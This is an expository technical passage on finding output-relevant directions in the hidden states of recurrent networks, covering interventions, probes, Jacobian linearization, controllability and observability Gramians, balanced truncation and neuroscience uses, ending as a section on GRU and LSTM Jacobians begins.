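# Finding output-relevant directions in gated recurrent networks by local linearization

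## What does it mean for a direction in a hidden state to affect the output?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a neural network that works through a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Researchers train such networks to classify text, to predict the next word of a sentence and, in neuroscience, to model how populations of neurons produce behaviour. At step $t$ the network combines the hidden state $h(t)$ with the input $x(t)$ to get the next hidden state, and a second function, the readout, turns the hidden state into an output:

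$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), \qquad y(t) = g(h(t)).$$

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) uses "state" to mean the variables that, together with the present input, determine how a system evolves, regardless of its earlier history. An early input can therefore affect a late output only through the hidden states in between. This makes the hidden state the obvious place to look for what a network has retained, and to intervene.

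The simplest recurrent network, the vanilla RNN, has the update $F(h,x) = \tanh(Wh + Ux + b)$. Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$. Tanh acts on each coordinate separately and squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. It is almost linear near zero and almost flat far from zero. GRUs and LSTMs, two widely used designs, have more elaborate updates with learned gates, but they fit the same general form. The readout is often linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant.

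A hidden state with $n$ coordinates is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a vector $v$ of length 1. It may be the axis of a single unit or a combination of all the units' axes. *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) studies text classifiers trained on news articles and product reviews. The GRUs had 256 coordinates and the LSTMs 512, so many directions could have no effect on the output.

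### Interventions and their effects

An intervention is a deliberate change to the hidden state at one step, after which the network runs on unaided with the same inputs as before. If the change replaces $h(t)$ by $h(t) + \varepsilon v$, then $\varepsilon$ is its size. Its effect $k$ steps later is the output with the change minus the output without it:

$$e_k(\varepsilon, v) = \tilde y(t+k) - y(t+k),$$

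where $\tilde y$ is the output of the altered run. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps after the intervention over which effects count, so $k$ runs from 0 to $H$. The choice of horizon matters more than it may seem to. A direction can leave the present output exactly as it was and change the one ten steps on.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, apply the same subtraction to transformer language models, with the log odds between two possible answers as the output. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, show why the later steps count in a recurrent network by intervening on an LSTM language model. They trained separate classifiers to predict from the LSTM's internal activations whether the main verb of a sentence would be singular or plural. Then they stopped the LSTM just after the subject of each test sentence, shifted the hidden activation and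 the memory cell slightly to bring the classifiers' predictions closer to the correct answer, and let the network continue. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unaltered network slightly preferred the wrong form "suggest", but after a shift at "estimate" it clearly preferred "suggests", four words later. Across the test set, the share of sentences in which the network favoured the right verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and on nonsense versions of the sentences it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%.

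### Variance, decodability and output relevance

In that experiment, a classifier could read a variable off the hidden state, and pushing the state towards the correct reading changed the output. But a variable can be decodable without affecting the output. The state may vary a lot along a direction while the network processes ordinary data, and principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by this variance. A classifier, or probe, may be able to decode some variable from the state's position along the direction. The direction may also be output-relevant, meaning that an intervention along it appreciably changes present or later outputs. Variance and decodability can be measured from a recording of hidden states alone, but output relevance depends on $F$ and $g$, which the recording does not contain.

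A vanilla RNN with three units is enough to pull the properties apart. Let it start from zero and receive two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each of them +1 or −1 at random at every step:

$$h_1(t+1) = \tanh(2a(t)), \quad h_2(t+1) = \tanh(0.1\,b(t) + 2h_3(t)), \quad h_3(t+1) = \tanh(0) = 0,$$

with the output $y = 10\,h_2$.

| Unit | Share of total variance | What a probe can decode | Effect of adding 0.1 to the unit |
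|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 99% | the last value of $a$ | none at any step |
| $h_2$ | 1% | the last value of $b$ | +1.0 at once |
| $h_3$ | 0% | nothing | none at once, then +1.9 or +2.0 one step later, depending on $b$ |

PCA would return $h_1$ as the leading component, and a probe would recover $a$ from it without error, but deleting the unit would never change the output. Unit $h_3$ is constant in all the data, so nothing can be decoded from it, but the output is very sensitive to changes in it.

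In trained networks too, the directions with the most variance can differ from those that affect the output. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained RNNs to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a cue. When the output weights were small at the start of training, the two largest principal components were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). When those weights were large, the two largest components reconstructed practically none of it ($R^2 = 0.005$), and a good fit required eight components, although five dimensions held 90% of the variance. The leading components rotated the same way for both cues, while the output rotated in opposite directions. *Dynamical Mechanism of Sampling-based Stochastic Inference under Probabilistic Population Codes* (2021)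 describes a trained RNN whose first two components are nearly orthogonal to the readout weights, while the third to fifth markedly affect how much the output varies.

Both of these results concern only the present output, so they show that variance is a bad guide to relevance at horizon zero but leave longer horizons open. A component that the readout ignores at the current step can still feed, through the recurrent weights, into one that the readout uses at a later step, as $h_3$ does in the toy network. A feedforward network, which has no later steps, provides another example. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that classifies its inputs by two features, one easy (linear) and one hard (highly nonlinear), and computes both correctly on unseen data. In the last layer before the output, where the two features play the same role, the easy one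 accounts for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

Decodability is an unreliable guide for a different reason: information can enter with the inputs and stay in the hidden state even if the task does not need it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders, including bidirectional LSTMs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the last hidden state of one such encoder with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 80.4% after training on equally many sentences of mixed tense and 50% by chance. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors used as inputs, since probes on encoders of the same kind with random initial word vectors reached only about 63%. Ravichander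 and colleagues varied the training task but did not intervene on the hidden state, so their result does not show what a push along the tense direction would have done.

### What the derivative gives

The direct way to measure how much a direction affects the output is to move the hidden state along it and rerun the network. This takes little compute for one direction, but there are infinitely many directions, and the effect of each may depend on the hidden state and the size of the change. Testing some directions also can't rule out effects in the untested ones. At a given hidden state, however, a finite set of derivatives approximates the effect of a small change in any direction.

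The derivative of a function of one variable is its slope. A function that takes $n$ numbers and returns $m$ has a slope for every pair of an output and an input, and the Jacobian is the $m \times n$ matrix that holds them all. The update of an RNN has two Jacobians. The recurrent Jacobian $J^{\text{rec}}$ contains the derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the present one, and the input Jacobian $J^{\text{inp}}$ its derivatives with respect to the input. Around a chosen state and input $(h^e, x^e)$, they give the first-order expansion

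$$F(h,x) \approx F(h^e,x^e) + J^{\text{rec}}\,(h - h^e) + J^{\text{inp}}\,(x - x^e).$$

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) analyze text-classifying RNNs this way in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, with a single number as the output. Aitken and colleagues do the same for GRUs and LSTMs.

Now follow an intervention through the expansion. At step $t$ the altered and unaltered runs differ by $\varepsilon v$. One step later they differ by about $J^{\text{rec}}\varepsilon v$, and every further step multiplies the difference by the recurrent Jacobian at that step. If $c$ is the vector of readout weights, the effect after $k$ steps is

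$$e_k \approx \varepsilon\, c^\top J^{\text{rec}}(t+k-1)\cdots J^{\text{rec}}(t)\, v.$$

Apart from $\varepsilon$, everything to the left of $v$ is a single row of $n$ numbers. Multiplying this row by any direction $v$ gives the predicted effect per unit of size. In the toy network with $b(t) = +1$, the row for the present output is $(0, 10, 0)$, the row for the next one is $(0, 0, 19.8)$, and all later rows are zero. The entry for $h_1$ is zero in every row, which proves that $h_1$ has no first-order effect on the output. No set of trial pushes could prove this. The number of rows also limits how many independent directions can have a first-order effect. With one output and a horizon of 10 there are eleven rows, so in a GRU with 256 coordinates at least 245 dimensions have no effect to first order.

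The same analysis applies to inputs. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, worked out what one word contributes to the final hidden state of a network that classifies reviews. A word $x$ that arrives $k$ steps before the end contributes $(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} x$, and the contributions of all the words add. An analyst wants to know how strongly inputs drive the state along a direction, as well as how sensitive the output is to it. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) warns of directions to which the output is highly sensitive but which the data rarely excite, and $h_3$ is an extreme case. Linear control theory summarises these two properties in a pair of matrices called Gramians.

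All of this holds only near the point of expansion, because the formula is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the network's response is not. When $b = +1$, adding 0.1 to $h_3$ should change the next output by 1.98 according to the derivative, and the actual change is 1.92. Adding 1 should change it by 19.8, but the actual change is 8.7 because the larger addition moves $h_2$ onto the flat part of its tanh. The direction was right in both cases, but the second prediction was more than twice the actual change.

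### Editing, ablating and monitoring

People who work on a hidden state usually want to edit it, ablate part of it, or monitor it. Editing changes the state so that the network behaves differently. Ablation removes the component along some direction to find out whether the network needed it. Monitoring reads a variable from the state while the network runs. In the toy network, a monitor built on a probe can be perfectly accurate about $a$ while its readings have no bearing on anything the network will output.

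An ablation that doesn't change the output is hard to interpret. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating two hidden states, a slow high-level one and a fast low-level one. Linear probes on the high-level state predicted with 88% accuracy whether a cell violated a row constraint. Removing the probes' directions from the state changed the solutions about as little as removing random directions did. But ablating the whole high-level state at every step cut the accuracy per cell by 19.3 percentage points, so the network did use this state.

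Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the directions found by the probes have no special causal role. Their comparison supports this, but it does not establish whether the network uses the *variable*. The network may not use row violations at all, or it may use them along directions that the probe did not pick out, since probes are fitted to the labels and recorded states, without the readout. The Jacobians can help to distinguish these possibilities. If the rows $c^\top J^{\text{rec}}\cdots J^{\text{rec}}$ are all nearly orthogonal to the probe's direction, a small ablation along it could not have affected the output, so its failure is no evidence about whether the network uses the variable. If some rows are not nearly orthogonal and the ablation still did nothing, either the component it removed was tiny or the first-order prediction was wrong for an ablation of that size.

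A positive result can also mislead. Suppose two runs of the toy network differ only in the last value of $a$. Copying the whole hidden state from the run with $a = +1$ into the run with $a = -1$ changes $h_1$ but leaves every output the same. Copying only the component along the diagonal between the $h_1$ and $h_3$ axes adds 0.96 to both units, and with $b = +1$ the next output increases by 8.7. This wrongly suggests that the network was using $a$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the same mechanism in language models. The copied direction combines a causally disconnected direction, here $h_1$, which correlates with the variable, and a dormant one, here $h_3$, which can affect the output. Researchers disagree about how often this mechanism explains real findings.

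Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, the effects of copying orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of copying the whole. Copying one part can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole only if copying the rest moves the output back. In the toy network, the derivative assigns +19.1 to the diagonal and −19.1 to the direction at right angles to it, which cancel as they should. The true effects, +8.7 and −10.5, do not cancel because copies of this size are outside the range where the theorem's approximation is good.

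An intervention can go out of range for reasons other than its size. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural and altered states for three common intervention methods and found that all three produced states unlike those the network reaches by itself. They consider this harmless for claims about behaviour if the difference lies in directions that don't change the output, but a problem if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. Anyone relying on an intervention therefore needs to know which directions affect the output over a stated horizon, near the states the network visits, and how large the intervention can be before that local answer stops being true.

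## How does linear control theory find the directions that inputs reach and outputs reveal?

If a network's recurrent and input Jacobians stay the same from step to step, its first-order expansion is a linear system. The hidden state, the input and the output, each measured from its reference value, then obey

$$h(t+1) = A\,h(t) + B\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,h(t),$$

where $A$ is the recurrent Jacobian, $B$ the input Jacobian and $C$ the matrix of readout weights. Control engineers use such systems to steer machines whose internal state they can measure only in part. (In a network driven by changing inputs, products of different Jacobians replace the powers of $A$ used below.)

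Two dimensions are enough to make the directions that inputs drive differ from those that affect the output:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input enters the second coordinate, $h_2$. At each step, $h_2$ keeps half of its value and adds its full value to the first coordinate, $h_1$, which keeps 90% of its own value. The output is $h_1$ alone.

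### The rank tests

Start the system at zero and apply inputs for $k$ steps. Each input passes through $B$ when it arrives and through $A$ at every later step, so

$$h(k) = B\,x(k-1) + AB\,x(k-2) + \cdots + A^{k-1}B\,x(0).$$

The states that inputs can reach in $k$ steps are therefore the combinations of the columns of the controllability matrix, $R_k = [\,B \;\; AB \;\; \cdots \;\; A^{k-1}B\,]$. Each extra step adds columns, but if the state has $n$ coordinates, steps after the $n$th add no new directions, because $A^n$ is a combination of lower powers of $A$ by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem. Inputs can reach every state if and only if $R_n$ has rank $n$. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, give a simple example in which inputs can't reach every state, where two coordinates hold their values and receive the same input. The two stay equal whatever the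 input is, so the state never leaves a line.

Dahleh and colleagues call this property "reachable" and keep "controllable" for systems that inputs can bring back to zero from any state. The two properties can differ when $A$ is singular. For example, if $A = 0$, every state returns to zero in one step without any input, even if no input can move it. Much of the neuroscience literature uses "controllable" for both, and here a controllable direction is one that inputs can reach.

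The earlier formula for the effect of an intervention becomes simpler here. Displacing the state by $v$ changes the output by $Cv$ immediately, by $CAv$ one step later, and so on. Stacking the matrices $C, CA, \ldots, CA^{k-1}$ gives the observability matrix $O_k$, and a displacement leaves the output unchanged for $k$ steps exactly when $O_k v = 0$. As with controllability, checking $n$ steps is enough, so every nonzero displacement eventually changes the output if and only if $O_n$ has rank $n$. Replacing $A$ by its transpose and $B$ by $C^\top$ turns the controllability test into the observability test, so each theorem about controllability has a counterpart about observability.

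Both tests come out positive in the example:

$$R_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad O_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero at the top right of $O_2$ means that a push on $h_2$ doesn't affect the output at first, and the 1 below it means that the push affects the output one step later. Dahleh and colleagues give a physical example, a particle that swings back and forth while someone measures only its position. One measurement gives no information about the velocity, but a second one does unless it comes a whole number of half-periods later, when the position doesn't depend on the velocity at the first measurement.

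Almost every trained network will pass these tests, because training hardly ever sets a weight to exactly zero and a tiny weight counts as much as a large one. If we change the 1 in $A$ to 0.001, $O_2$ still has rank 2, but a unit push on $h_2$ never moves the output by more than about 0.0015. Moore (1981), in *Principal component analysis in linear systems*, pointed out that an arbitrarily small change to a model can alter the dimensions of its controllable and unobservable subspaces, which also causes trouble for textbook algorithms that try to compute them. His remedy was to inject signals into the system and apply principal component analysis to the responses, which gives working approximations of both subspaces. This approach measures how strongly each direction responds, so a direction that responds very weakly can be treated as one that does not respond at all.

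### From rank to size: the Gramians

To measure the strength of a response, square the changes and add them up. Over a horizon $H$, the observability and controllability Gramians are

$$W_o(H) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} (A^\top)^k C^\top C A^k, \qquad W_c(H) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k.$$

Multiplying out $v^\top W_o v$ gives $\sum_k \lVert CA^k v \rVert^2$, the sum of the squared changes in the output after a unit push along $v$. Kao and Hennequin (2019), in their review for neuroscientists, *Neuroscience out of control*, call this the energy that a pulse along $v$ evokes in the output. A push of size $\varepsilon$ evokes $\varepsilon^2$ times as much energy. For a push of fixed size, the total effect is largest along the eigenvector of $W_o$ with the largest eigenvalue. The other eigenvectors are at right angles to it, and their eigenvalues rank them by the effect of the same push.

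In the example, a unit push on $h_1$ changes the output by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 at steps 0 to 3. A unit push on $h_2$ changes it by 0, 1, 1.4 and 1.51 over the same steps, and the effect then slowly dies away. The squares of these changes add up as follows:

| Horizon $H$ | Push on $h_1$ | Push on $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 5.24 |
| 10 | 4.74 | 15.3 |
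| no limit | 5.26 | 18.5 |

The ranking of the two coordinates reverses when the horizon increases from one step to two. Over a long horizon, the squared effect of $h_2$ on the output is 3.5 times that of $h_1$, although $h_2$ would seem irrelevant from the readout weights alone.

The controllability Gramian $W_c$ measures how strongly inputs move the state along a direction $v$, and its inverse gives the smallest input needed to reach $v$. If each input channel receives a unit pulse in turn, the squares of the state's movements along $v$ at each step add up to $v^\top W_c v$. To put the state at $v$, the stacked inputs $u$ must satisfy $Ru = v$, where $R$ is the controllability matrix with as many columns as the Gramian has terms. If $RR^\top$ has an inverse, the smallest such $u$ is $R^\top(RR^\top)^{-1}v$. Since $RR^\top = W_c$, its squared length is $v^\top W_c^{-1} v$. In the example,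 with no limit on the number of steps, this squared length is 0.057 for $(1,0)$ and 0.80 for $(0,1)$, about 14 times as much. Although the input enters through $h_2$, $(1,0)$ takes less input to reach because $h_1$ accumulates the signal from $h_2$, while $h_2$ decays quickly. The states that inputs of total squared size 1 can reach fill an ellipsoid whose axes point along the eigenvectors of $W_c$ and whose half-lengths are the square roots of the eigenvalues. This follows from the general description of ellipsoids in Stanford's *Controllability and Observability* (2001).

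### Infinite horizons and stability

As $H$ grows, the sums settle down if $A$ is stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. Adding up infinitely many terms is then unnecessary. Every term of $W_o$ after the first is an earlier term with $A^\top$ on its left and $A$ on its right, and $W_c$ has the same structure, so the limits satisfy the discrete Lyapunov equations

$$W_o = A^\top W_o A + C^\top C, \qquad W_c = A W_c A^\top + B B^\top.$$

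These are linear in the unknown entries, and the example is small enough to solve by hand. For $W_o$ the upper left entry obeys $q_{11} = 0.81\,q_{11} + 1$, so $q_{11} = 5.26$. The next equation, $q_{12} = 0.9\,q_{11} + 0.45\,q_{12}$, gives 8.61, and $q_{22} = q_{11} + q_{12} + 0.25\,q_{22}$ gives 18.5. Solving for $W_c$ in the same way yields

$$W_o = \begin{pmatrix} 5.26 & 8.61 \\ 8.61 & 18.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_c = \begin{pmatrix} 18.5 & 1.21 \\ 1.21 & 1.33 \end{pmatrix}.$$

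An input pulse is a unit push on $h_2$, and the output is $h_1$, so the entry 18.5 in both matrices is the sum of squares of the same sequence, 0, 1, 1.4, 1.51 and so on. Work on neural circuits mostly uses continuous time, where the second equation becomes $AW_c + W_cA^\top + BB^\top = 0$ and stability means that the eigenvalues have negative real parts. Chen's *Controllability and Observability* presents the two versions side by side.

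Requiring stability is restrictive for networks that remember. If the 0.9 in the example were 0.99, the entry for $h_1$ in $W_o$ would be 50 instead of 5.26, and at exactly 1 the sum would diverge. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* faced this restriction with linear models fitted to recordings from monkeys. It used the top eigenvectors of the observability Gramian as the "most amplifying" directions, which was possible only for stable models. In one animal, 90% of the models with context-dependent inputs were stable, but in one of the two contexts only 60% of the models with context-dependent dynamics were. A finite horizon would have avoided the problem, since a finite sum exists for any $A$. It also suits a network that processes 20-word sentences better than an infinite horizon does.

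### What PCA measures

Suppose that the inputs are white noise: independent from step to step and across channels, with mean zero and variance 1. The present state is then independent of the next input, so the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the state changes by

$$\Sigma(t+1) = A\,\Sigma(t)\,A^\top + BB^\top.$$

In a stable system, $\Sigma$ converges to the value that makes the two sides equal, which gives the Lyapunov equation for $W_c$. The controllability Gramian is therefore the covariance of the hidden state under white-noise input. PCA diagonalises this covariance, so it finds the directions that inputs drive most strongly. Kumar, Frank and Bouchard (2024), in *Identifying Feedforward and Feedback Controllable Subspaces of Neural Population Dynamics*, note that control theorists have known this since Moore's paper but neuroscientists had not recognised it. The calculation does not involve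 $C$, so PCA does not take the output into account.

In the example, the first principal component lies 4 degrees from the $h_1$ axis and accounts for 94% of the variance, but a unit push along the second component evokes an output energy of 17.2, compared with 6.5 along the first. Selecting coordinates by variance would keep $h_1$ (18.5) and discard $h_2$ (1.33), even though $h_2$ has the larger total effect on the output. Selecting them by readout weight would do the same, because the weight is 1 for $h_1$ and 0 for $h_2$.

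The covariance equals the Gramian only if the inputs are white noise. If the inputs are independent over time but have a covariance $S$ across channels, $BSB^\top$ replaces $BB^\top$. If they are also correlated over time, as the words of a sentence are, the covariance gains further terms and no longer equals the Gramian. Kumar and colleagues consider white noise a reasonable assumption for brain recordings, where nobody measures the inputs. Someone with a trained network has both the inputs and the weights, and can compute the Gramian and the actual covariance separately.

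### Non-normal amplification

Both eigenvalues of $A$, 0.9 and 0.5, are below 1, so a push should fade. The push on $h_2$ instead grows to one and a half times its size before it fades. The eigenvectors explain this. They are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -0.4)$, only 22 degrees apart, and the push is a difference between two much larger vectors:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = 2.5\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} - 2.5\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

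At the start the two cancel along $h_1$. The first shrinks by only a tenth at each step and the second by half, so they stop cancelling and the output rises. Later both are small and the output falls.

A real matrix $A$ is normal if $AA^\top = A^\top A$, which means that its eigenvectors can be chosen to be at right angles to each other (in the complex sense where they are complex). Symmetric matrices are normal. In a stable normal system, no such cancellation can hide a large component, and the length of a displacement never grows. The matrix in the example is non-normal, and this separates the two Gramians more than the choice of input and readout does. If inputs drive both coordinates and the readout shows both, so that $B$ and $C$ are identity matrices, the leading eigenvectors of $W_c$ and $W_o$ are still 62 degrees apart. If $A$ is then replaced by a diagonal matrix with the same eigenvalues,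 0.9 and 0.5, both Gramians become the diagonal matrix with entries 5.26 and 1.33, and PCA would find the most observable direction.

Connectivity in the brain is non-normal because each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, a regularity known as Dale's law. Kao and Hennequin restate a 2009 result by Murphy and Miller in terms of controllability and observability. In networks where strong excitation and inhibition balance, a small imbalance between them grows into a large balanced pattern of activity, so the most observable directions are orthogonal to the most controllable ones. Artificial recurrent networks do not have to obey Dale's law, but ordinary training does not make their recurrent Jacobians symmetric either.

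Kumar and colleagues studied how non-normality affects the difference between PCA's subspaces and "feedback-controllable" subspaces, in which a controller could estimate the state from the outputs and correct it efficiently. They proved that the two criteria have the same critical points when $A$ is symmetric and every coordinate receives independent input. In simulated 200-neuron networks that obeyed Dale's law, the angle between the two methods' two-dimensional subspaces grew almost steadily with non-normality. The angle was above 67 degrees in recordings from rat hippocampus and averaged between 49 and 68 degrees in three sets of recordings from monkey cortex. The feedback-controllable subspaces also predicted the animals' behaviour better than PCA's in all four datasets. This shows that PCA can miss relevant directions, but not what a push along those directions would do, because the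 result concerns decoding and feedback controllability is a different quantity from observability.

### Combining the Gramians

Building a smaller model of the same system requires directions that inputs reach *and* outputs reveal. An exercise in Dahleh and colleagues leads to the standard measure. The problem is to find the largest possible total squared output from time 0 onward when the inputs up to time $-1$ have total squared size 1 and are zero afterward. Those inputs affect the later output only through the state $\xi$ at time 0. The smallest total squared input that reaches $\xi$ is $\xi^\top W_c^{-1}\xi$, and the total squared output that follows is $\xi^\top W_o\,\xi$. When the total squared input is 1, the largest possible total squared output is therefore the largest eigenvalue of $W_cW_o$.

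The Hankel singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $W_cW_o$. In the example, the eigenvalues are 139 and 3.87, so the singular values are about 11.8 and 2.0. The larger eigenvalue, 139, is the maximum output energy that a past input of unit energy can evoke.

A change of coordinates can make both Gramians equal to the same diagonal matrix, whose diagonal entries are the Hankel singular values. In these "balanced" coordinates, each axis is as controllable as it is observable, and balanced truncation shrinks the model by deleting the axes with the smallest values. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical guarantee that the worst-case gain of the error is at most twice the sum of the deleted values. Reducing the example to one dimension would therefore cause an error with a gain of at most 3.9,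 compared with the full system's gain of 20 for a constant input. The remaining coordinate is a weighted sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$, with 1.75 times as much weight on $h_2$. Unlike PCA, balanced truncation accounts for how a push on $h_2$ later affects the output.

Chahine and colleagues apply balanced truncation to state-space models, which are sequence models whose layers contain linear recurrences that the Gramians describe exactly. Early in training, they compute both Gramians for each layer, keep the fewest dimensions whose Hankel singular values make up a chosen share of the total, and continue training with the smaller matrices. The reduced models trained faster and preserved performance that was lost in models built at the same final size from the start. In their review, Kao and Hennequin use balanced truncation to reduce a 200-neuron linear network to eight dimensions with almost the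 same response to time-varying inputs. They speculate that the method could help reverse-engineer networks trained on tasks, which often need many units for training to find a solution that turns out to be low-dimensional.

### The units of a push

The size of a unit push depends on the units of the state coordinates. Suppose we record $10h_2$ instead of $h_2$. The system's behavior is unchanged, but the variance of the second coordinate rises from 1.33 to 133, and PCA now ranks it first. Its entry in $W_o$ falls from 18.5 to 0.185, because a push of 1 in the new units is a push of 0.1 in the old ones. In general, if $\tilde h = Th$, the Gramians become $TW_cT^\top$ and $(T^{-1})^\top W_o T^{-1}$. Their eigenvalues and eigenvectors change, unless $T$ is a rotation or reflection, in which case the eigenvalues stay the same and the eigenvectors transform with the coordinates. The eigenvalues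 of the product $W_cW_o$ stay the same under any invertible $T$, so the Hankel singular values are still 11.8 and 2.0.

Kumar and colleagues describe their PCA criterion, the volume that inputs can reach within a subspace, as independent of coordinates too, which is true of the volume if the matrix that defines the subspace changes along with the state. PCA's answer still changes in the example because PCA also requires the rows of that matrix to be orthonormal, and rescaling a coordinate breaks this condition.

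No choice of units is neutral, so the choice depends on the question. To find which natural variations of the state matter most to the output, one can measure each push relative to how far inputs ordinarily move the state in that direction, using coordinates in which $W_c$ is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of $W_o$ in those coordinates are the squared Hankel singular values. For edits that add a vector of fixed length to the raw hidden state, the raw $W_o$ in the network's own units is appropriate.

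### Driving a direction and writing to it

Inputs can move the state only through $B$, but a person who edits the hidden state of a simulated network can set any coordinate to any value. The effect of an intervention along $v$ therefore depends only on observability, not on $W_c$. To first order, its total squared size is $\varepsilon^2 v^\top W_o v$.

The three-unit toy network, with outputs $y = 10h_2$ and a unit $h_3$ that feeds $h_2$, shows how wrong the combined measure can be for this purpose. No input reaches $h_3$, so its controllability is zero. A pruning algorithm should remove it, and balanced truncation would do so with no loss, because $h_3$ never does anything without interventions. But with $b = +1$, a unit push on $h_3$ has a predicted output energy of 392, against 100 for a push on $h_2$. Anyone worried about edits or disturbances to the state should therefore rank $h_3$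 first.

In experiments on brains, the inputs are restricted as well, because light can stimulate only some neurons. If the available patterns are the orthonormal columns of a matrix $E$, the leading eigenvector of $E^\top W_o E$ gives the best combination of them. Kao and Hennequin simulate this case, using observability to choose how to stimulate a subset of neurons to excite a different neuron. The optimal pattern evoked a much larger response than typical random patterns of the same energy.

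An experimenter can still use controllability to spot pushes that may be too large. In a direction that inputs rarely drive, even a small push can take a nonlinear network out of the range where its derivatives approximate its behavior well. In the two-dimensional example, a push of 1 on $h_1$ is 0.23 standard deviations of its activity under white noise, while the same push on $h_2$ is 0.87.

### Uses in neuroscience

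*Models of communication and control for brain networks* notes that studies of brain networks have concentrated on controllability and applied observability much less, and attributes this to historical influences. But observability matters more for predicting what a perturbation does to behaviour.

Kao and Hennequin gather several findings that observability could explain. Motor cortex recovers surprisingly well after light pulses disturb it, and a model that Duncker and colleagues fitted to monkey recordings suggests that the pulses mostly excite weakly observable directions, which decay fast. In macaques, a small subspace of activity in visual area V1 predicted activity in area V2, while other dimensions had little influence on V2 but accounted for a non-negligible part of V1's variance. Kao and Hennequin also suggest that controllability could explain why monkeys that move a cursor by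 brain activity struggle when a new mapping requires patterns outside their usual repertoire, because such patterns would need much larger inputs. These are mostly reinterpretations of existing experiments, and they are consistent with the theory but do not test it rigorously.

A study of the worm *C. elegans*, which Kao and Hennequin also describe, comes closer to one. Its researchers used structural controllability, an extension of the rank idea, to predict which classes of neurons the worm needs to control its muscles. Removing one predicted class, which had not been investigated before, caused small but significant impairments of movement. This success does not carry over directly to pushes on a state, because the study predicted whether control would suffer when neurons were removed, and removing a neuron changes $A$ itself.

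The distinction between driven and sensitive directions also holds in nonlinear networks trained to remember. In *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023) trained 50-neuron networks to hold one of six cues over a delay. They then searched for the starting activity, of limited size, from which a decoder could best identify the cue at the end. With symmetric connections, the best starting activity resembled the pattern in which the network finally settled. With unconstrained connections, it was nearly orthogonal to that pattern. Confining the starting activity to the space of the final patterns worsened memory only in the unconstrained networks, and confining it to the orthogonal space worsened memory only in the symmetric ones. Stroud and colleagues explain the difference with a two-neuron linear model much like the example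 above, in which the most amplifying direction differs from the persistent one only if the connections are not symmetric. They also found signatures of the same strategy in recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex.

All these methods need $A$, and estimating it from recorded activity can give inaccurate results. In *Neuroscience out of control*, a talk given some months before the review of the same name, Hennequin (2019) fitted five-dimensional linear models to simulated recordings of a system driven by noise. The fits recovered the observability Gramian less accurately than the controllability Gramian, and predicted the effects of stimulation poorly. A likely reason is that noise seldom moves the state along weakly controllable directions, so the recording contains little information about the dynamics there. Fitting a linear model to the recorded hidden states of an RNN would have the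 same problem, but the network's own equations give the derivatives in every direction, including those missing from the data. Kao and Hennequin expected that recurrent networks in highly nonlinear regimes might need further extensions of the theory, and doubted that any single nonlinear version of each Gramian would satisfy all the definitions that agree in a linear system.

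## What do the Jacobians of vanilla, GRU and LSTM networks contain?

Applying the chain rule to a network's update equations gives the recurrent and input Jacobians, the $A$ and $B$ of the linear theory. Each Jacobian is a sum of a few terms, and each term describes one way a small change at one step affects the next.

Below, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and $\operatorname{diag}(v)$ is the diagonal matrix with $v$ on its diagonal. Every gate is the output of a sigmoid, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, which lies between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's slope is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which peaks at 1/4 when the gate is half open ($\sigma = 0.5$) and falls to 0.09 at $\sigma = 0.9$ and about 0.01 at $\sigma = 0.99$. The slope of tanh is $1-\tanh^2$, which is at most 1.

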